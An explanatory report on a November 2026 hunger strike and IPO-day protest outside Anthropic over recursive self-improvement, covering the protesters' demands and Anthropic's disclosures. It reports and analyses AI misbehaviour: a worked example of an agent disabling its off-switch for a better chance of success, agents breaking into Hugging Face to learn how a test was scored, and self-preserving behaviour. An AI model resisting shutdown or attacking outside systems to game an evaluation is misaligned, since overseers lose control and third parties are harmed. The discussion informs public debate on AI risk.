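# The November 2026 hunger strike outside Anthropic over recursive self-improvement

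## What happened outside Anthropic's offices in November 2026

On 23 November 2026 Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of the AI company Anthropic. He wants Anthropic to stop using AI to build more capable AI. Four days earlier, on the day the company's shares began trading, a crowd had protested there over the same issue, and police had arrested four people for blocking the doors. Callender was still refusing food on 2 December, the tenth day of his strike and the date of the latest known report.

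### The company and the terms

Anthropic develops Claude, a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. Dario Amodei is the company's chief executive, and its offices are at 500 Howard Street in downtown San Francisco. Anthropic both sells AI and warns the public about it, which was a large part of the protesters' complaint. Pho reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) that they came to Howard Street to remind people that the company having a very profitable day had also talked about the end of the world. Pho noted that Anthropic had told investors in its paperwork for the share sale that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

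Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems building more capable AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. To build a new model, people have to think up experiments, write the code that runs them, read the results and decide what to try next. If a model can do those jobs, and the model it helps build can do them faster or better, each model may speed up the development of the next. The protesters fear that this loop would move too fast for anyone to understand or stop. *Photos* (Malen, 2026), a picture report for the news site Mission Local, described RSI as a "potentially catastrophic runaway process".

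Anthropic and the protesters use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) slightly differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's website, defines RSI as the point at which an AI system could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. "We are not there yet," the company writes, although it also describes already handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) defines RSI more broadly, as an AI system improving its own capabilities, with each improved version better at making the next improvement. Callender's slogan is that Anthropic should "stop doing RSI". Under Anthropic's definition, the company has not begun RSI, so the slogan makes more sense under the broader one, where RSI is a process already under way and full autonomy is where it ends.

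An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which anyone with a brokerage account can buy them on a stock exchange. US law requires the company to first file a disclosure document, the S-1, describing its finances and the risks to investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on Thursday 19 November, in the largest public offering ever, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). The headline of Malen's report put the IPO at $1.5 trillion, which must be the value of the whole company rather than the amount investors paid for new shares. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.

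A hunger strike is a public refusal of food to press a demand or draw attention to it. Strikers usually still drink water. They harm their own bodies and count on the other side, or onlookers, being unwilling to watch. Some strikers fix the length in advance, while others continue until someone meets a condition or their health fails. The two strikers outside Anthropic were one of each kind.

### Thursday 19 November: the protest on IPO day

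La Vie Zine's *Anthropic’s IPO day marked by celebration, caution, and protests* (2026) describes a day that began with an orderly rally. Protesters with signs gathered in front of the building at around 11 a.m. under the name BanRSI and practised chants, including "Ban RSI, we don't want to die!" A charter bus had brought some of them from Berkeley, where much of the AI safety movement lives and works. One of the organisers taped the property line along the pavement so that people could stay on the public side. The building's security guards, who had been telling people all morning not to sit on the ledge, thanked him. Some passing drivers honked in support, and a construction worker shook his fist and told the protesters to get a job.

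Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, described the crowd as AI researchers and members of the community. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who wrote "AI 2027", a scenario of how AI could harm humanity, told the crowd that he saw "a vibe shift happening" as the public woke up to the dangers. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, also spoke. Jacob Coxon attended too. He had been a researcher at Anthropic until September, when he publicly resigned and accused the leaders of AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

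The protesters' reasons for coming varied more than their chants suggest. KQED found worries ranging from an AI bubble in the markets, which has nothing to do with extinction, to laboratories using powerful models they cannot control to drive their own research. The latter is close to a definition of RSI. Sam Watts, who works in AI cybersecurity and was visiting from London, complained to La Vie Zine that the law regulates AI less than pizza-making. Others named Anthropic in particular. Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) quotes Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who later helped block the entrance, calling the company "the corporation that is the closest to achieving recursive self-improvement".

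They also disagreed about who should act. Malen heard calls for bans on AI, on Anthropic and on RSI, three demands of very different scope. According to Focal News, protesters wanted lawmakers to regulate the whole industry. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety non-profit Palisade Research, said governments should next forbid companies to develop technology that the companies themselves say endangers everyone. That appeal to governments was made outside Anthropic's offices because the company was in the news that day. Thomas Sorgen argued more directly that the building itself, which she called the "crime scene", was the place for non-violent action.

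Around noon some of the crowd crossed the line the organiser had taped. Photographs show five people starting a sit-in at the entrance, among them Guido Reichstadter and Cynthia Papermaster, an organiser for the Bay Area branch of the anti-war group Code Pink. Papermaster invited people from the BanRSI rally to join, and dozens did, sitting or standing in the doorway. The protesters stayed when private security guards asked them to leave, and the San Francisco police arrived.

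By 2:30 p.m., reporters from Mission Local had seen at least four protesters in handcuffs for blocking the lobby's front doors. Much of the crowd had gone home by then. Those who remained chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one of the four away. The police then formed a wall in front of the doors, and demonstrators kept holding up signs and pacing around the building.

"Stop AI" is also the name of a San Francisco protest group, and the people Pho saw still pacing after the arrests were its members. The group wants the development of advanced AI to end and practises civil disobedience, which means breaking a law openly and without violence, for instance by blocking a door, and accepting arrest. Reichstadter, one of the four people police arrested, is a co-founder. He had held his own hunger strike at the same address in September 2025, when The San Francisco Standard (2025) quoted him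 as saying, "We are in an emergency." The BanRSI organisers had taken care to keep their rally lawful, and most of those who protested on 19 November took no part in the action in the doorway that led to the arrests.

It is less clear what charges the four face. Lieutenant Mark Moreno of the San Francisco police told Pho that each would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. That suggests a minor offence, but Moreno is not on record naming one. The police department confirmed that it had made arrests but, citing its open investigation, did not give the number or the charges. KQED therefore reported "around four" arrests. The figure of four seems reliable, since Moreno used it and Mission Local's reporters counted at least four people in handcuffs.

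Estimates of the crowd's size differ. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) put it at around a hundred people, Mission Local and KQED both reported more than 100, and La Vie Zine reported roughly 120. A contributor to Indybay, a site where Bay Area activists publish their own reports, wrote of several hundred. Only La Vie Zine's figure is tied to an hour, 11 a.m., and because people came and went, the total attendance over the day would be higher than a count at any one moment. Even so, the lower range is the better estimate, because all four newsrooms would have been unlikely to miss a crowd of several hundred. By that estimate, the IPO protest was smaller than one that Futurism reported some months after Reichstadter's 2025 strike, when nearly 200 people with a group named Stop the AI Race stood outside the same headquarters and asked Amodei to commit publicly to pausing development.

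Police in New York made a separate set of at least four arrests the same day, when protesters rushed to block the front door of the Nasdaq building in Times Square, as Wilkins reported in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (2026). One group that took part, Stop Funding Billionaires, argued mainly on financial grounds that early investors could cash out, while teachers' and firefighters' pension money would flow into Anthropic's shares through index funds and take the losses if the price collapsed. One of those arrested also objected to the use of AI by the US military and immigration police. The New York protesters shared some common ground with those in San Francisco, since they called for a freeze on what they regarded as reckless AI development, but only the San Francisco protest focused on RSI.

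### From 23 November: the hunger strike

Callender began his hunger strike the following Monday, separately from the IPO protest. He announced it on his own X account and set eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike if met. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), an article on the technology site Gizmodo, does not link the strike to any organisation. The protest may have encouraged him, or the IPO may have prompted both, but the order of events alone does not show that the protest led to the strike.

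Published accounts include few details about his life. Davis referred to him as someone "going by the name Elliot Callender" and relied on his posts, which show him demonstrating against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the few months before the strike. Mission Local later reported that he was 22.

Callender posted a numbered update each day. On the second day, 24 November, he wrote that another person had joined him. Sky Parker planned to fast for four days. If Parker began that Tuesday, the fast would have ended on Friday 27 November. Unlike Callender's fast, Parker's had a planned end, and it was much less dangerous. Headlines about "activists" on hunger strike obscure this difference.

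The update from the third day, 25 November, was the most widely reported, but outlets interpreted it differently. Callender raised the prospect of a fast of 40 days or more. The headline of Ferreira's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (2026) describes him as threatening to go that long, but the words Ferreira quoted are milder, saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days". TechSpot took the remark as a statement of what he could endure. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of another outlet's report, nearly reversed its meaning, reporting that he hoped to avoid so long a protest in order to spare the company bad publicity. The quotation supports a reading between these, in which he pressured Anthropic by pointing out that a long strike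 would bring it bad press but did not promise to reach day 40.

In the same update, he said he had spoken on the pavement with several Anthropic employees and with people he believed were connected to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and that they were sympathetic. His account is the only source for this, and InternetUA reported it second-hand. Sympathy from employees would also not mean that they agreed with his demands.

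He named OpenAI as his next stop, but reports conflict on what would send him there. TechSpot reported that he would take his demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agreed to put a warning about AI on its products, while InternetUA reported that he would go if Anthropic refused. TechSpot's version fits his own terms better. The warning is one of the conditions that would end the strike, so he would have no reason to leave if Anthropic refused.

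Thursday 26 November, the fourth day of the strike, was Thanksgiving, an American holiday centred on a large family meal. Several people came to sit with Callender around a table laid with empty plates. He posted a photograph, thanked them, and wrote that he was grateful "we still seem to have an opportunity to improve our situation". The guests gave up a holiday dinner in solidarity, but nothing in Davis's account suggests that any of them kept fasting afterwards. The protest was well chosen, since American passers-by would understand an empty plate on Thanksgiving without explanation. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment.

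News coverage has left some confusion about how long Callender has gone without food, which matters because a fast grows more dangerous with time. On Friday 27 November, Ferreira and TechSpot reported in headlines that the strike was entering its third day, while Davis reported that morning that it was entering its fifth. Davis was right by Callender's own numbering. Callender labelled Thanksgiving day 4, which makes Monday 23 November day 1 and Friday 27 November day 5. The "third day" stories drew on his update of 25 November but appeared two days later without correcting the number. InternetUA repeated it on 28 November, when it was three days out of date. Anyone who counted forward from those headlines would put him at day 7 or 8 on 2 December, when he was at day 10.

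Later reports agree with Callender's numbering of the days. On Monday 30 November, a Mission Local photographer found him at the entrance in an orange jacket, beside a board that read "Hunger strike day 8". He held a sign telling Anthropic to stop doing a "really stupid idea", a phrase with the initials RSI. Early on Wednesday 2 December, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that he was on his tenth day. By then he had gone about nine full days without food, depending on when he ate his last meal.

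By then the strike had lasted more than twice as long as Parker's planned fast. No later reports have emerged of the strike ending or of Anthropic making a concession. If Callender has continued the strike, 5 December is day 13.

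## What Callender demands and why

Callender will end his hunger strike if any one of eight things happens. TechSpot paraphrased the whole list, and Davis quoted some of Callender's wording. Anthropic could easily meet one condition by putting a warning on its products. It could meet another by giving up AI development, which would be an enormous sacrifice. The other six are largely outside the company's control.

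### The eight conditions

| What would end the strike | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every one of its products | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty | Anthropic |
| Countries ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | National governments |
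| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt domestic RSI | The state or federal executive |
| Callender decides that he has a better use for his time | Callender |
| Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers, if Callender finds their work credible |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody, short of a disaster |
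| Callender's health deteriorates past limits he has set | Callender, who set the limits and would have to act on them |

These demands are alternatives, but a reader could think Anthropic has to meet all of them, because Davis introduced the treaty lobbying and the warning as "other demands", on top of the call to stop RSI.

The warning would harm Anthropic's business far less than the halt. To meet the second condition, the company would have to stop work on new models while its rivals continued, and then run Claude and pay its staff with the 20% of its money not spent on lobbying. Its shares had been trading for four days when the strike began, and the new shareholders seem very unlikely to agree. The warning would only require Anthropic to write and display a page of text. Some customers might leave, and lawyers might quote the text in court, but the company has already published a similar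 warning to investors, so it would admit little new.

Callender's slogan, and the demand on his sign, is that Anthropic stop RSI, but none of his eight conditions is simply that. If Anthropic announced that people would do all the work on its next model and changed nothing else, it would meet the demand on the sign but none of the conditions as TechSpot reported them. It could also end the strike by putting up the warning, and go on using Claude to build the next Claude. The likeliest explanation is that Callender thinks one company's restraint would achieve little while its rivals kept going. He pairs the halt he asks of Anthropic with money for a treaty, and a treaty or an executive order would bind other companies too.

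Callender's treaty condition requires a halt to AI research, development and training in general, while his executive-action condition requires only a domestic halt to RSI. The treaty would be bilateral, presumably between the United States and China, though TechSpot names neither country. According to TechSpot, Callender has also urged people in California to phone Governor Gavin Newsom and ask for a special legislative session on RSI. Such a session would not by itself end the strike, because his condition calls for executive action rather than new legislation.

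The remaining conditions make more sense as reasons to give up than as demands. Callender wrote that he would stop if something made it "a better marginal use of my time" to work on, for example, cognition enhancement (improving people's ability to think). That is, he would stop if another day of other work would achieve more than another day of fasting. He may have chosen that example because some people who fear advanced AI hope that smarter humans could solve safety problems that today's researchers have failed to solve.

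His condition about a new framework for how agents decide probably follows from his argument. Much of the fear of advanced AI rests on a theory of how an agent with a goal would choose its actions. With a better theory, researchers might find that the fear is misplaced, or developers might learn how to build agents that stay under control. If that is what he means, he has named a discovery that would change his mind, which few protesters do. But neither outlet gives his reasons, and he would judge what counts as credible.

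The other two conditions are practical. One is three days without working infrastructure, when nobody would be paying attention to a protest and a man weakened by fasting would be in particular danger. The other, as Davis quoted it, is that his "health deteriorates beyond statistics" he has set. Callender seems to have chosen measurable limits, but news reports do not give the figures. By his own terms, he does not intend to fast to the death, though the limits protect him only if he chose them well and keeps to them.

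### Instrumental convergence and the Hugging Face incident

According to TechSpot, Callender wants Anthropic to go beyond the heading and explain to users why AI systems with very different goals might behave in similar and dangerous ways. He also wants the company to say how long researchers have been discussing the risk of human extinction, and to direct users to an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts at other companies.

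The first of these topics is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012. An AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to make money on the stock market would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off halfway.

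An AI might resist shutdown even if nobody designed it to value its own survival, because being shut down would keep it from finishing its task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and no chance if someone switches it off, and there is a 10% chance that someone will. Its overall chance of success is 90% of 90%, or 81%. If it can disable the switch first, its chance rises to 90%. An agent that always picks the action most likely to complete its task will therefore disable the switch, even if the task is only sorting invoices.

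Davis explained instrumental convergence as the idea that AI can accomplish its goals in unanticipated ways. That is looser than the thesis and leaves out what makes it alarming. According to the thesis, capable AI systems would tend to make similar mistakes, taking resources that people need and preventing people from stepping in. If AI systems merely did surprising things, their mistakes might vary widely, and many would be harmless.

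The example doesn't show that any actual AI will behave this way, because its agent cares only about its task. An agent that also gave enough weight to letting people switch it off would leave the switch alone, and developers try to train their models to accept correction. A critic can therefore accept the whole thesis and still expect well-trained models to be safe. Callender's best reply is that developers would need to be confident that the training had worked, in every model and in situations they had not tested, and that the Hugging Face incident is relevant to whether they can be.

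In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, whereas TechSpot described a single agent that compromised accounts at four services. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

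Callender probably listed the incident because of that motive. The agents attacked an outside company as a means to an ordinary goal. Users who might dismiss instrumental convergence as philosophy would learn that something resembling it had already happened at a leading company, with real victims.

The incident is stronger evidence that AI developers can be careless than that AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, and a model doing someone's accounts might be much less likely to try hacking. People also discovered and investigated the incident, which they could not have done if they had permanently lost control. The agents did not build a better AI, so the incident is not direct evidence about RSI. It does support a narrower premise of Callender's argument, that a leading developer can fail to keep its agents within the limits of a test.

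### Why self-improvement would leave less time to correct mistakes

Instrumental convergence would be a reason for caution even if AI progressed slowly. The protesters consider it urgent because they expect RSI to leave people less time to notice that a model has gone wrong and fix it.

Suppose testers need six months to discover that a new model has learned a goal its developers did not intend. If the company builds a new model once a year, the testers find the fault in time to keep it out of the next one. If AI systems do the development and a new model arrives every month, the company will have built six more models before anyone finds the fault. The faulty model will also have helped build its successors, perhaps by writing their code or the tests meant to catch such faults. And if instrumental convergence holds, a more capable successor with the same fault would be better at avoiding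 correction.

Anthropic accepts much of this. According to TechSpot, the company acknowledged in June that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for humans to lose control. The same month, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors. Callender and the company therefore seem to disagree less about the danger than about what Anthropic should do before its rivals agree to slow down.

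Other critics of Anthropic have made the same complaint in harsher terms, though few would go on hunger strike over it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement described the pursuit of RSI as "breakneck".

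Testing could keep pace with faster development only if safety work accelerated at least as much as everything else. That is possible, since AI that speeds up the building of models may also speed up the search for their faults, and the testers might then need only two weeks instead of six months. But competition gives companies a stronger motive to speed up the work that produces a better product. The testers would also be relying on AI systems to check other AI systems, which works only if they can trust the ones doing the checking.

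Timing is a harder problem for Callender. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway RSI. One false alarm does not show that runaway RSI cannot happen, and AI systems do far more of the development work now than they did then. But a hunger strike is a tactic for an emergency. If runaway RSI is decades away, Callender has little reason to hold one this November, even if Callender's account of the mechanism is right.

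### Why a company that warns investors should warn users

The last step of the argument is about honesty. Anthropic told investors before the IPO that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. The law required that disclosure, but investors choose to take a risk, and as investors they can lose only what they paid. If AI killed everyone, the dead would include Claude's users and billions of people who had never used it. It seems perverse to warn investors and not the people with more at stake.

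Guido Reichstadter, who fasted at the same address in 2025, stated the moral premise more bluntly when he told Futurism that the AI companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives" and had no right to do so. A product warning would fall well short of asking everyone's permission, but the company responsible would at least have told people about the risk they bear.

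The best evidence of what Anthropic believes comes from its own staff. A disclosure document may be weaker evidence, because lawyers list every misfortune they can think of in case investors sue over a risk that the company left out. The staff were under no such pressure. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives, two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said (Fortune, 2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote. In the fuller version that Newport quoted, he put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

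That figure is Hubinger's personal estimate, not the company's, and nobody can check it against past cases. Callender's heading, "AI might kill everyone", does not depend on the figure, since it means only that this is possible. A company whose head of alignment science puts the chance above one in ten would struggle to call the heading false.

A more serious difficulty is that users can do little with the warning on their own. A smoker can protect himself by giving up cigarettes, but giving up Claude doesn't make anyone safer from advanced AI, because the danger comes from the development of the technology and not from one person's use of a chatbot. The warning is more like a notice telling residents that a factory upstream might poison the river, which is useful if they can act together. Callender's appeal to Californians to call the governor suggests he hopes users will do so. InternetUA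 gave the number of users he wants warned as about 250 million, a third-hand figure. If even a small fraction of them contacted their representatives, politicians would notice.

Anthropic could also point out that it has already made its fears public. In July 2026 it released a commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took it to imply exactly what Callender wants the company to state. Anyone who saw the advert and understood it that way would learn little from a warning. But an implication is easier to miss than a plain sentence, and a company chooses what goes into its own adverts. Viewers may also take talk of world-ending technology as a boast about the product's power, which would be harder to do with a notice about AI agents breaking into another company. The people who would gain most from the warning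 are those who use Claude for work or homework and do not follow news about AI, and they may well be the majority.

The warning would be easy to provide, but that is also its main weakness, because it would not slow RSI. Anthropic might find it useful, since the company could say that it had told everyone and that they had kept using the product. Disclosure also does not settle whether the conduct is acceptable. Newport's title calls Hubinger's admission a threat to kill billions of people, and being candid about a threat does not make it acceptable. If Callender believes his own heading, a label seems like very little to accept in exchange for ending a hunger strike.

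He could reply that a modest demand is the only kind that one man with no organisation behind him has any chance of winning. A refusal would also embarrass Anthropic more than a refusal to shut down its research. Few people would expect a company to give up its business because of one protester, but Anthropic would find it harder to explain why it will tell users less than it told investors. If it did put the words on its products, customers, employees and journalists would naturally ask why it is building the technology at all. The strategy is reasonable, but it depends on people reading the warning, and most people click past notices they see every day.

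### "40+ days" and the plan to go to OpenAI next

Callender said that a fast of "40+ days" would be bad press for Anthropic, and the full sentence, as Ferreira quoted it, ends with the words "to pressure them". The remark is close to a threat because it states the purpose of the fast and names the harm to Anthropic. The threatening part, which he leaves unspoken, is that a young man might come to serious harm outside the company while reporters counted the days. But he does not firmly promise to fast that long. The words "if I had to" make the length depend on how long Anthropic refuses, and under his own conditions the strike ends if his health passes the limits he set, which could happen well before day 40. He also does not say how likely he thinks so long a fast is.

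Davis reported that Reichstadter ended his fast at Anthropic's offices after 30 days. A 40-day fast would therefore be the longest known outside the company, which may be why the number made headlines.

If Anthropic puts up the warning, Callender plans to make the same demand of OpenAI, according to TechSpot. Callender has already demonstrated against both companies. Anthropic could fairly complain that if it alone told customers "AI might kill everyone," it could lose some of them to a rival whose models were just as dangerous but carried no warning. If OpenAI carried the same warning, neither company would gain an advantage over the other.

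OpenAI would probably find the demand harder to accept than Anthropic would, because the paragraph about Hugging Face would require OpenAI to acknowledge its own failure to ChatGPT users, while Anthropic would be describing a competitor's. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit gives OpenAI good reason not to publicize the attack to its users.

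It is unclear whether Callender would fast again at OpenAI or press the demand another way. TechSpot says only that he would take the demand there, and InternetUA says only that he would keep up the pressure. A second fast soon after a long first one would be far more dangerous.

The plan also gives Anthropic a reason to refuse. If Anthropic posted the warning and Callender moved on to OpenAI, other activists would learn that a hunger strike can change what an AI company does, and the next striker might ask for much more than a warning. Employers and governments often refuse even small concessions to hunger strikers for the same reason. Anthropic could reduce this risk by publishing the warning and saying it was doing so because the warning is true. Judging by Hubinger's statement, at least one of its senior researchers already believes that it is.

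## Anthropic's case for continuing

Anthropic's leaders share much of Callender's fear but draw a different conclusion. They argue that other companies will build advanced AI whether or not Anthropic does, that the world is safer with a careful developer among the leaders, and that a slowdown has to cover the whole industry. They made this case in Anthropic's IPO filings and in two essays by Dario Amodei. In the second essay, published on 30 November, the eighth day of the hunger strike, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

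### Why Anthropic builds what it fears

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers and governments can change the odds of an AI disaster, and rejects the view some people hold that the odds are fixed, like a roll of the dice. A terrorist will get less help from a model whose developer has built good safeguards and tested them. People are less likely to lose control of a model if its developer trained it carefully, can examine its inner workings and will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei writes that the risk will never be zero, but that the right choices can make it very small.

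If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped development unilaterally, another company would probably build an equally capable model within months. The world would gain little time, and Anthropic would lose its influence over how the others behave.

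Amodei calls that influence the "Race to the Top", and his main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He does not say which practices have spread this way, and he is not a neutral source. His promise in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic is a better example. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry, although that practice would be spreading through government rather than through competition for staff.

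Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but its lead also makes rivals hurry. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks this drawback outweighs the benefit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards AI far more capable than people. He believes even the best practices are nowhere near good enough, in which case the first race doesn't make up for the second. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that this would work to some extent.

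The disagreement depends on how much faster the industry moves because Anthropic is in it, which nobody has measured. If its rivals would have moved almost as fast anyway, Anthropic's good example has little downside. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the company's own leaders would make that judgment, and they would lose more than anyone else by stopping.

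### Existential risk and rivals in the S-1

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October. About 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). These risks include human extinction as well as more ordinary concerns. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights two of the latter, the company's dealings with the Pentagon and Amodei's personal reputation.

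The filing's phrase about existential risks to humanity is part of a longer, more guarded sentence. Anthropic attributed the concern to people inside and outside the company, without asserting the danger itself, and wrote that the danger would arise if developers lacked appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The warning to investors was therefore weaker than the one Callender wants on Anthropic's products, so the company could not meet his demand by repeating the sentence to users.

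Anthropic also told investors, more bluntly, that AI systems might take harmful actions "independently and at scale". It listed "self-preserving behaviors", which instrumental convergence would predict, among the possible causes. ABC News also quotes the company admitting that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before.

Anthropic also disclosed that it uses AI in its own research. It warned that using AI to build more capable AI could create a significant safety risk, especially if progress sped up sharply, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

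Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, went further and took "closing the loop", meaning RSI, to be the core of Anthropic's business plan. He read the filing as telling investors that the company would lose to its rivals without RSI. This is a critic's summary, not the company's wording. If it is accurate, the IPO sold shares in a business built on the activity that Callender wants stopped. Such a plan would also fit badly with Amodei's September statement that developers should pursue RSI "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic could reconcile the two by saying that it plans to automate much of its research while people stay in charge, but a company that expects to lose without automation has a strong motive to keep reducing what those people do.

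Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow its progress only if the whole industry did. Within five weeks Amodei announced a delay that no other company had agreed to match, so Anthropic has done more on this point than Mowshowitz expected.

New shareholders have little power to stop Anthropic from slowing down. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, so outside investors might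 object to a costly pause but could not outvote them. Anthropic's leaders therefore cannot easily blame the stock market for a decision to continue.

### The RSI threshold

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own set of rules for which safeguards it must have in place as its models reach set levels of capability. One of those levels concerns RSI. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) quotes Anthropic's definition: "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

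The definition requires that progress has sped up dramatically and that AI is the reason. Suppose Anthropic's models improved as much in six months as they once did in a year. That might meet the definition if Claude had done the extra research, depending on whether a doubling counts as dramatic, but not if the company had simply bought twice as many computers. The definition doesn't require AI to work autonomously, so Anthropic could meet it while people still approved every experiment. That makes it easier to meet than Anthropic's definition of RSI in *When AI builds itself*, which requires an AI system to develop its successor with no human help.

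Anthropic revised its disclosures on 2 November in an S-1/A, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Hunt, the company now told investors that it might "imminently" meet the definition. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. It had not designated any current model as past the threshold, but it was still assessing the data.

Gizmodo later wrote that Anthropic had passed the threshold, but Anthropic wrote in the amendment of 2 November that it had made no such designation. Companies often amend an S-1 more than once before an IPO, so Anthropic might have changed its answer in a later version, but the claim is unconfirmed until someone points to the passage. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026), published by Gizmodo on 30 November, described the company's precautions against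 RSI but did not say that it had crossed the threshold.

If a model passed the RSI threshold, Anthropic's own rules would require further precautions, as Januschewsky explains in *Anthropic RSI-Warnung* (2026), but development would not automatically stop. Anthropic itself would decide whether a model had passed the threshold. The company told investors that it was considering changes to the policy to keep people in control of developing frontier models, though Hunt notes that it gave no date.

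Januschewsky thought most reports had missed the most interesting sentence in the amendment, in which Anthropic admitted that it had in the past noticed a large acceleration in its own development only after it had happened, and that this might happen again. The passage is about the speed of development, which matters more here than model capability, though some news reports that quoted it, including one by InternetUA, took it to mean that new models had turned out more capable than the staff realised. If Anthropic crossed the threshold in March and noticed in May, it would have worked for two months without the extra precautions. The admission strongly supports Callender's worry that RSI would leave too little time to catch mistakes.

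Anthropic admitted that it had misjudged its own speed, which a company would have little reason to do if it only wanted to impress investors. This is some evidence against the view of sceptics, who suspect that Anthropic was advertising because investors like to hear that a company is about to invent something extraordinary. It was also sensible for Anthropic to warn of the threshold before reaching it, since it had previously noticed too late.

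In the amendment, Anthropic also wrote that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive frontier models by itself, without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if that became technically possible. This is close to what the protesters say, but it is a forecast about safety, not a promise. "Meaningful" supervision could also range from a researcher checking each decision to one reading a weekly summary.

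### Amodei's plan for slowing the industry

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September for slowing down. The first was RSI. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He described RSI, in the protesters' broader sense of the term, as already starting across the industry, including at Anthropic. So by its chief executive's account, Anthropic has begun what Callender is telling it to stop.

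His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he did not see the attack as OpenAI's failure alone.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
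2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

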